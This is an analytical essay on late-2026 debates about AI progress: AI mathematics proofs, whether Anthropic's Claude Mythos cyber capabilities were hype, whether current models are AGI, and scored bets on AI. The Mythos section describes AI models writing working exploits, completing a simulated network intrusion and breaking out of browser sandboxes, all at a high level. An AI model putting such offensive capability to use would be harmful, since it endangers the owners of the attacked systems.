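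However, AI could progress faster in mathematics than elsewhere without its skill being confined to mathematics. More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof, so the model had to work largely in ordinary mathematical prose. By Newport's account, the unit distance model also worked without the elaborate checking software that earlier systems relied on. Neither fact shows how much Lean contributed to training. The best test of Marcus's argument would be to follow the same models over time on work that experts can grade but computers can't. If those scores stayed flat while mathematics scores rose quickly, he would be right. If they rose, but more slowly than in mathematics, he would be right about the gap but wrong to expect the skill not to spread.

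Even a skill limited to checkable work could matter a great deal. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI.

Lean also can't grade every part of mathematics. In a lecture in July, Tao distinguished between solving open problems and building theories, the definitions and methods that let people see why results are true. He warned of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces true results faster than anyone can absorb them. Marcus saw no evidence in August that Astra could build theories. A little evidence has appeared since then. Other researchers reused techniques from the unit distance disproof within days, and the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis has already led to follow-up work. But the full proof arrived as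 code that no person could read through. Леви reports in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* that mathematicians have since started a project on Tao's blog to turn the proof into text that people can understand.

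## Claude Mythos and the charge of marketing, 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said the model was too good at hacking to put on general sale. It kept most of its evidence secret because publishing it would have helped attackers. Outsiders therefore had much less to go on than the mathematicians who could check OpenAI's proofs for mistakes, and critics called the announcement marketing.

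### What Anthropic claimed and what it published

The claims concerned finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use, and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. People often confused these two skills. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at both, and that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

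Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would have to pay.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's evidence. Its clearest result used flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The paper also describes a few flaws that Mythos Preview found and developers had since fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

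More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so the researchers could not describe them, and they admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for some of the secret reports. Once Anthropic releases one of these reports, anyone can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it since the hash was made. Until then, readers have to trust the company about what the report contains.

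### The argument from motive

Anthropic had a commercial interest. It planned to charge for Mythos, and it sold shares to the public that November. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, called the announcement "a marketing post". She told Mashable that its vague language raised the question of whether Anthropic was "trying to garner further investment".

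Gary Marcus became more hostile over two months. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the model was not as bad as Anthropic said, but he praised the company's "admirable restraint" and called for government oversight. Soon afterward he wrote that he felt "we were played", to a certain degree. By June, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he described a seven-year routine of "Scare, hype, release".

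The routine he had in mind began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the danger that people would misuse it, for example to produce fake news. OpenAI released increasingly large versions and then the full one in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Marcus noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, had helped write the announcement.

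The fear about GPT-2 looks exaggerated in hindsight, because companies have since released far better text generators. That is a reason to be warier of the next warning from the same people. But OpenAI warned about what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic reported a measured skill that others could test.

Marcus also argued that the world had not ended and that Mythos had suddenly stopped being too dangerous to release. The model Anthropic put on general sale in June was Claude Fable 5, which was of the same class as Mythos but had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to release models of this class, once it could block their most dangerous outputs. The release came quickly, but it did not reverse that position. The lack of a disaster in those two months is also weak evidence about how dangerous Mythos was, because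 few people could use it.

*Against credulous AI hype* makes the argument from motive more carefully. It advises readers to treat model releases skeptically, as advertising, but adds that this does not make everything in them false. To illustrate how much the motive matters with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives a claim like Anthropic's a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Because the company would be keen to make the announcement either way, the reader judges the announcement only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 4, or 33%. An outside test then produces a result that is ten times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the odds to 20 to 4, or 83%.

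| Likelihood ratio of the announcement | Belief after the announcement | Belief after the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignore it) | 20% | 71% |
| 2 (interested source) | 33% | 83% |
| 8 (trusted source) | 67% | 95% |

A reader who ignores the company altogether still ends up at 71%. If a company would say the same thing whether or not it was true, its statement isn't evidence either way, and the claim is as likely as it was before. An announcement should lower belief only if a company is more likely to make it when the claim is false. That could happen if the announcement left out something that a company with a true claim would be expected to publish.

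### What was missing from the announcement

Khlaaf also made an argument of this kind, pointing out that Anthropic had not said how many of the reported flaws were false alarms, how Mythos compared with existing security tools, or how much human review the results had needed. These were fair questions, regardless of whether Anthropic stood to profit.

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws rested on only 198 manual reviews. A random sample of 198 would have been large enough. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the reports, and random sampling would have given that figure a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the sample was not random, because Anthropic sent the contractors the reports it considered most severe.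 The 89% also measures agreement about severity rather than how many reports were false alarms.

Anthropic later published better numbers in an update. Davi Ottenheimer, a security blogger who had called the launch "ALL marketing" in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, reviewed them. Mythos had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real. Ottenheimer was right that the number of confirmed flaws, roughly 1,590, was far lower than the headline number. But if even half of the remaining high-rated reports were real, the total would be more than 3,800, so "thousands" was probably true.

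In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport observed that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 such flaws, and that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark where Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He was right that finding flaws was not a new ability. But the benchmark scores gave little information about exploits. Anthropic's published Firefox comparison, which Mythos led by 181 to 2, was much closer to what had worried the company.

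### Did smaller models find the same flaws?

The critics' favorite evidence came from Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists Marcus, Newport and the security expert Bruce Schneier among those who cited it. NewsX reported that Yann LeCun replied to an AISLE post by calling the "Mythos drama" "BS from self-delusion".

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing a flaw that Mythos had found in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

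Fort acknowledged that the models did not have to find the right piece of code in a project that might have hundreds of thousands of files, but argued that a good search system would narrow the search for them. Anthropic also narrowed the search, by pointing each copy of Mythos at a different file. But a file contains much more code than a single function. When the security company Semgrep gave other models a whole file containing a flaw that Mythos had found, none identified it, according to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*. Given only the relevant function, they came closer, but none found the flaw reliably.

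A reader named Chase Brower then gave one of Fort's models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions and published the results. Every model found the flaw in the uncorrected code on every run. Only one consistently identified the corrected code as safe, and three reported a vulnerability in it on every run. Those three gave the same answer for both versions, so their success on the original test is no evidence that they can find flaws.

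AISLE and Semgrep both sell security products, so anyone who rejects Anthropic's results because of its commercial interest should reject theirs too. Looking at what each company tested makes more sense. Fort showed that one small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could analyze this code well once somebody had located it. He did not show that small models could search a whole project or build a working exploit, and he wrote that Mythos was almost certainly outstandingly capable. The Decoder nevertheless used the phrase "myth of Claude Mythos crumbles" in the headline of its report.

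### What outside tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Those three successes could partly be luck, but Mythos also averaged 22 completed steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

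The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model, and how worried should we be?*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. These results did not support the most alarming coverage, such as a New York Times column that, by Marcus's account, expressed concern about children accidentally blowing up the power grid.

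Marcus made a related point in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, writing that Anthropic had made the model's job easier by turning off sandboxing, which limits the damage from a successful attack. That was a good objection in April. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd that leaves a browser engine's sandbox on. Mythos Preview broke through completely on 21 of 41 known flaws. No other model did so on any of them in the same setup, though one other model did on two with special software. Anthropic tested its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

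On a second academic benchmark, with protections off, Mythos exploited 157 of 898 flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

The broadest review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

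The review also explained why some critics had found the two models equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that performed similarly to GPT-5.5, and on several older benchmarks both models scored too close to the maximum to show a difference. Epoch did its own analysis, but some of the scores in its index came from Anthropic. However, the AI Security Institute's own tests support the same conclusion.

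Marcus had called Mythos only "incrementally better" than earlier models, which was wrong for exploits. The critics who expected rivals to catch up soon have a better case, since a seven-month lead means the existing trend would have reached the same level by about November 2026.

Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos was than older models at finding software flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious published vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given organizations a great deal of free computing to search with, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount of computing. The case of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, suggests they would have. Its developers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos, which found one minor flaw and raised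 four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools.

David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that finding vulnerabilities had never been the problem. "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix," he said. That backlog is a good reason to doubt that finding more vulnerabilities will make software safer. But it makes the better-supported half of Anthropic's claim more worrying, because unfixed flaws are more dangerous when a model can cheaply turn them into working exploits.

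### The attacks of fall 2026

On November 24 the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

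The rise is evidence against the view that AI hacking was only a story companies told to investors. Anthropic had warned in April that AI could make attacks more frequent, and attacks did become more frequent. But the rise does little to show that Mythos was a leap, because the attackers used cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to other models, and they got into systems that were already easy to attack. If anything, this supports Fort's view that cheap models matter.

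They probably did not have anything as good as Mythos, at least among the open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that the best one it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. Opus 4.6 had managed two exploits in several hundred attempts on Firefox.

The lack of novel attacks also does not show whether Anthropic was right to limit access. It could mean that the restriction worked or that Mythos was less dangerous than the company feared. What attackers do once they have models this capable will be better evidence. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected such models to become widely available within six to twelve months.

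## Whether current AI counts as general intelligence

People disagree about what would count as general intelligence, so nobody can check whether a model has it in the way outside testers could check whether Mythos was able to break into a browser. Critics have disputed several standards after models met them, and some enthusiasts have chosen definitions that current models already satisfy.

### The Turing test

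Turing imagined an interrogator exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass as the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person.

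Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. It did this well only when the researchers told it to act like a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly writes fewer than five words at a time. Without those instructions, interrogators picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which shows that they could tell some machines from people.

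Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. Interrogators were right 27% of the time when GPT-4.5 played a character and 64% of the time when it didn't. Both rates are below 70%, so the prediction came true, though later than Turing expected.

Passing the Turing test is weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing hoped. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the best signs that someone was human was ignorance of something that any AI should get right. The instructions for GPT-4.5's character told it not to show much knowledge, so it passed partly by hiding what it could do. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and is not a direct test of intelligence.

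Critics questioned the Turing test before any machine had passed it. Jones and Bergen acknowledged its limits as a measure of intelligence in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), when their best version of GPT-4 still fell short of the human participants. Others had objected much earlier. Keith Gunderson in 1964, and Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford in 1995, argued that people are poor judges of machines. In 1980 John Searle described a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for the characters, without understanding any of them. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that finds each reply in an enormous table.

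People who first objected to a test after a machine had passed it may have shifted their criteria. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) grants that language models have passed by many measures and asks whether that makes them intelligent. This is a fair question, and it shifts the criteria only if the person asking had earlier accepted the test.

### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence based more on learning than on performance. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs his benchmark, explains his definition as how efficiently a system acquires skills at unfamiliar tasks. On this view, Deep Blue had great skill at chess but very little intelligence, because its engineers had built the skill in.

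Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains green loops on a black background, and the second is the same except that the squares inside the loops are yellow. The solver then gets a new grid of green loops and must fill them in.

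ARC-AGI-2 has harder grids, some of which require several rules at once. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal by trying things. One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

| Version | Released | Earlier score | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2019) | 98.5% |
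| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% (March 2026) | 100% with a company's own settings, 81.2% with the standard setup |

The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except for Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%, which comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In the ARC-AGI-2 competition, where entries must run offline, the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year, almost as large an improvement as the leading companies' models made.

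Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are easy to misread because they penalize extra actions. A model's score for a level is the square of a ratio: the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the model needed. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1%, and one that finishes every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as a person gets 7.8%. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July 2026, but this doesn't show that it solved fewer than one in ten games, as Alberto concluded in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Alberto also noted that the previous OpenAI model had scored 0.43% three months earlier and that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued, which they did.

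The test setup also greatly affects the score. In late July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. Chollet replied that settings available to every customer are fair but that software made for the benchmark is not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

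There was a good reason for that rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using hand-made software, scored 97.1% on a game the software's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with OpenAI's settings and 70.3% with the standard setup. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, but OpenAI's settings allow a fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves.

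### Did each new version move the goalposts?

By Lakatos's standard, a new test is a fair replacement for an old one if its proponents explain what the old one missed and make a prediction that could fail. Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to resist memorization, and the top score rose only from 20% to 34% in about five years, while language models improved greatly at other tasks. In late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 80%. Chollet was right that memorization would not be enough, but o3, a language model, had learned to do more than memorize.

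The designers of ARC-AGI-2 named the abilities they expected models of o3's generation to lack, such as interpreting symbols and combining rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed exploration, planning, memory and working out goals as the abilities for ARC-AGI-3 before its games came out. Models did badly on both versions at first, as the designers had expected.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the designers choose tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Models therefore start with low scores by design, as they do on Bowman's test sets made from a model's mistakes. How long models take to catch up is more informative. They needed about five years for ARC-AGI-1, a year for ARC-AGI-2 and six months for ARC-AGI-3. If each version had exposed a fundamental barrier, catching up should have taken longer.

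ARC Prize also made a riskier prediction, that AI would need many more actions than people even when it won. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this was wrong. With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize published its failed prediction alongside the result, which few people in these disputes have done.

ARC Prize had also said from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so it did not shift its criteria when it declined to call Astra AGI in September. Its descriptions of the benchmark have been less consistent. When it launched its competition in 2024, it called ARC-AGI the only test that measures general intelligence. In May 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* likened the games' demands to those of real-world tasks. In September,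 ARC Prize emphasized that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only the May statement would have expected a score of 100% to mean more.

ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. The test will be fair if ARC Prize defines success beforehand. But models have overcome the three earlier versions, so a low first score should not persuade anyone that they will keep scoring low on this one.

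### What "AGI" used to mean

In the Nature essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are AGI. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They point out that no individual can do everything or is always right, so a machine shouldn't have to meet that standard either.

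They then sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the middle includes gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries. By February 2026 the best models had reached the first two levels. Very few people reach the highest, so a critic who requires it of machines is asking for more than general intelligence.

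Philosophers found gaps in the essay's argument. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that the essay defines AGI by what humans can do, yet dismisses the claim that AGI needs a body as human-centered bias. The essay's example is Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. That is a good argument about intelligence, but it doesn't show that a system without motor control can do almost everything on the essay's own list. Will Conner thought the essay also dealt too quickly with agency. It compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when asked, and concludes that intelligence doesn't require forming one's own goals.

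In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that the essay weakens the term "AGI". They say it originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, which high test scores don't establish. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but the models stayed confident when there was little evidence, while people were more hesitant.

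The reply relies on older definitions, above all one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V is how well the agent π is expected to do in an environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and simpler ones count for more.

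This supports the reply's main point, since any set of benchmarks covers only a tiny part of that range. It also does little to support the case for an oracle that only answers questions. But the formula counts only results, not how the agent gets them, whereas the reply argues that behavior is not enough without the right processes behind it. The formula also sets no threshold for AGI, so it can't show whether AGI has arrived.

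In a 2014 survey that the reply also cites, Ben Goertzel says a generally intelligent system should handle situations its creators did not anticipate and transfer what it learns. But he also covers several competing approaches to defining general intelligence, so it is hard to speak of one historical standard. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, meant systems that rival the human brain and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat economic definitions as a recent change, but Gubrud's definition already included useful work.

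Some early uses of "AGI" were much looser. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner as saying that around 2006 the term served mainly as a contrast to narrow systems, such as spam filters. A model that can translate, write software and prove theorems is clearly general in that sense.

The early definitions therefore don't settle the dispute. Chen and colleagues can say that models meet the looser ones. Their critics are right that handling unfamiliar situations was central to the stricter ones. In March 2026, the critics could have cited scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that models could not handle such situations. By September, results on that benchmark favored Chen and colleagues, at least for small games with fixed rules. The critics' stronger evidence now is the models' poor results on open-ended work. The MIT survey of company AI projects, which they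 also cite, is much weaker.

### When companies lower the bar

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in March 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently said AGI was already here, as had the physicist who invented the term. Huang has an obvious interest in the claim because Nvidia sells the chips that most AI companies use, but whether the claim is true depends on how AGI is defined.

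In 2024 Huang said that AI would reach AGI within five years if AGI meant doing very well on a set of tests, such as a bar exam. Current models probably meet that standard, but it is much lower than the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hong's tests of real work suggest that current models fall short of OpenAI's standard.

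If Huang still meant what he said in 2024, he didn't shift his criteria. But anyone who understands "AGI" as OpenAI's charter defines it will take the announcement to mean far more than exam results can support. Chen and colleagues complain of the opposite problem, that businesses won't call a system intelligent unless it is perfectly reliable, although no employee is. In both cases, people are letting commercial needs decide what the word means.

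### "It only predicts the next word"

Test scores cannot refute the view that language models, by their nature, cannot understand anything. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell called such models "stochastic parrots" that string words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. Much of their paper was about concerns that don't depend on whether models understand, including energy use and bias in training data.

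Critics have long described AI as only predicting words. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects recent examples, including the writer Cory Doctorow's description of AI as "just a word guessing program". deBoer makes the argument at more length in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*. In early 2026, when AI agents were posting to one another on a forum called Moltbook, deBoer wrote that the agents neither think nor feel. According to deBoer, they use statistical associations to pick one word after another, whereas people do not learn from impossibly large datasets or begin a sentence without knowing how it will end.

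The premise that models are trained to predict text is mostly true, though it leaves out the later stages of training. The argument is weak where it infers what a model learned from how it was trained. Predicting the next line of a proof is easier for a system that can follow the proof, so training for prediction could produce that ability. Whether it has depends on what happens inside the model.

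In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves. The network never saw a board, but the researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to suit the new board. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that when a version of Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it had often chosen the rhyming word before starting the second line. They could change the whole line by swapping that word. The Claude finding is evidence against deBoer's second contrast with people, since a model that writes one word at a time can still plan how the line will end.

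None of this shows that a model understands in every sense of the word. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revived the look-up table example to show that good answers can't prove intelligence by themselves. He is right as a matter of logic, but a table for every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 1,000 words would need 10^300 entries. A language model has nowhere near that much storage, so it has to work out most of its answers. Maudlin responds that language models only prove that an unintelligent system can be smaller than the table, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

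His point about background knowledge is better. Someone who knows that a shop sells wax fruit should look more closely at an apple there, and someone who knows how engineers built a chatbot can reasonably want more evidence from it than from a person. That is a reason to study the inside of models, and the findings could support either side. A critic who says that no finding would matter is no longer making a claim about what AI can do, so the argument gives no reason to expect a model to fail at a particular job.

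### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is a quantity that can rise from animals through people to superintelligent machines. In the letter that Alexander answered in October 2026, Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. If so, neither "more intelligent than people" nor "AGI" has a clear meaning.

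Alexander replied that the abilities of AI models rise together, so the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. He cites a study by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto in which a single number for each model's general ability accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores on tests as varied as grammar, trivia and programming. Human mental abilities are correlated too, which is the basis of IQ tests.

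He also compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper on why machines can never be larger than people. Size has many dimensions, so a snake can be longer than a person but not as tall. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person by any reasonable measure.

The best answer to Alexander's statistics is that abilities can rise together without being one thing. Shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic rise together among children aged 5 to 15 because all three depend on age, but shoe size barely predicts vocabulary among ten-year-olds. Newer models usually have more computation and better training, which could raise many separate abilities at once. One would therefore expect a strong common factor across several generations of models whether they have one general ability or many separate ones.

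Comparing models from the same few weeks removes some of that effect. In ARC Prize's results from the fall of 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Differences in the test setup may explain part of the gap, but two models with almost equal scores on one reasoning test can be far apart on another, so a single score isn't enough to compare them.

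Broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems may well be distinct abilities, but models can still quickly gain the one they lack. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, concluded that the two are independent because models scored above 90% in many subjects on a knowledge test but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89% on ARC-AGI-2.

Pinker is probably right that one number cannot fully describe a mind, but his conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow. If AI outperformed people at planning, persuasion, science and everything else they care about, it would matter little whether those were one ability or many. Alexander's forecast requires only that each of them keep improving. Correlations among past scores give some support for that, mainly for abilities people know how to test.

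Pinker's letter also contains an argument that doesn't depend on how many kinds of intelligence there are. Any system is limited by what it knows about the world, and some of that knowledge comes only from observation and experiment. A model that reasoned better than every doctor would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

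## Bets and scored predictions

A person who bets on AI has to say beforehand what would count as success, by when, and who decides. Written terms make it hard for the loser to change the standard afterward or for the winner to claim success too early, as Scott Alexander learned when he declared victory in a three-year bet after three months.

### Five pictures by June 2025

In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 painted well but muddled instructions about which object went where. Alexander guessed that such problems would go away "with a few months of future research". A reader who posted as Vitor thought they came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and called the problem "AI-complete", meaning roughly that solving it would take general intelligence. In June they bet $100 on five prompts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*:

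- Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth.
- Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat that wears a top hat.
- Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick.
- Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.

On June 1, 2025, the best image generator that either of them could access would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge. Some image generators refused to draw people, so the two agreed to accept robots instead.

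In September 2022, Alexander claimed in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won, because he thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Commenters disagreed, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, asked his professional labelers to grade the images. They passed only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander had written the "every particular" standard himself but applied it too generously. He withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

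Other people were also too optimistic. The Metaculus page for the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows that 85 forecasters gave it a 90% chance. In January 2024, Chen's team judged that DALL-E 3 had passed on two prompts, one fewer than the bet required. Late that year, a LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave a newer Google model a pass on four of the five prompts. Alexander gave a similar set of images three.

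On the day of the deadline, ChatGPT's GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Vitor was wrong that these scenes would need something close to general intelligence. But the problems took well over two years to solve, not the few months Alexander first guessed, and a bet with a single deadline doesn't penalize that error.

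The pass rule was also easier than it looks. If attempts are independent, a model that gets each image right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one correct image in ten tries, and a 77% chance of doing this on at least three of the five prompts. The rule therefore tested whether a model could draw such scenes at all. GPT-4o's five first-try successes are much better evidence of reliability than the bet required.

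In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won on the specifics of the bet but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality, the skill of understanding and building wholes from their parts. Marcus also appears to have commented on Astral Codex Ten that public examples available for training are a poor test of broad abilities, a point he said he had made in 2022. So he had not changed his criteria. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, written when models were still failing the bet's test, Chen had also asked how well the bet measured image understanding.

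Alexander himself reported that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper in front of it and a raven on its shoulder carrying a key. The bettors could have addressed much of Marcus's objection by having Gwern write a second set of prompts and keep them secret until the deadline.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks, here in shortened form:

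1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
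7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction.
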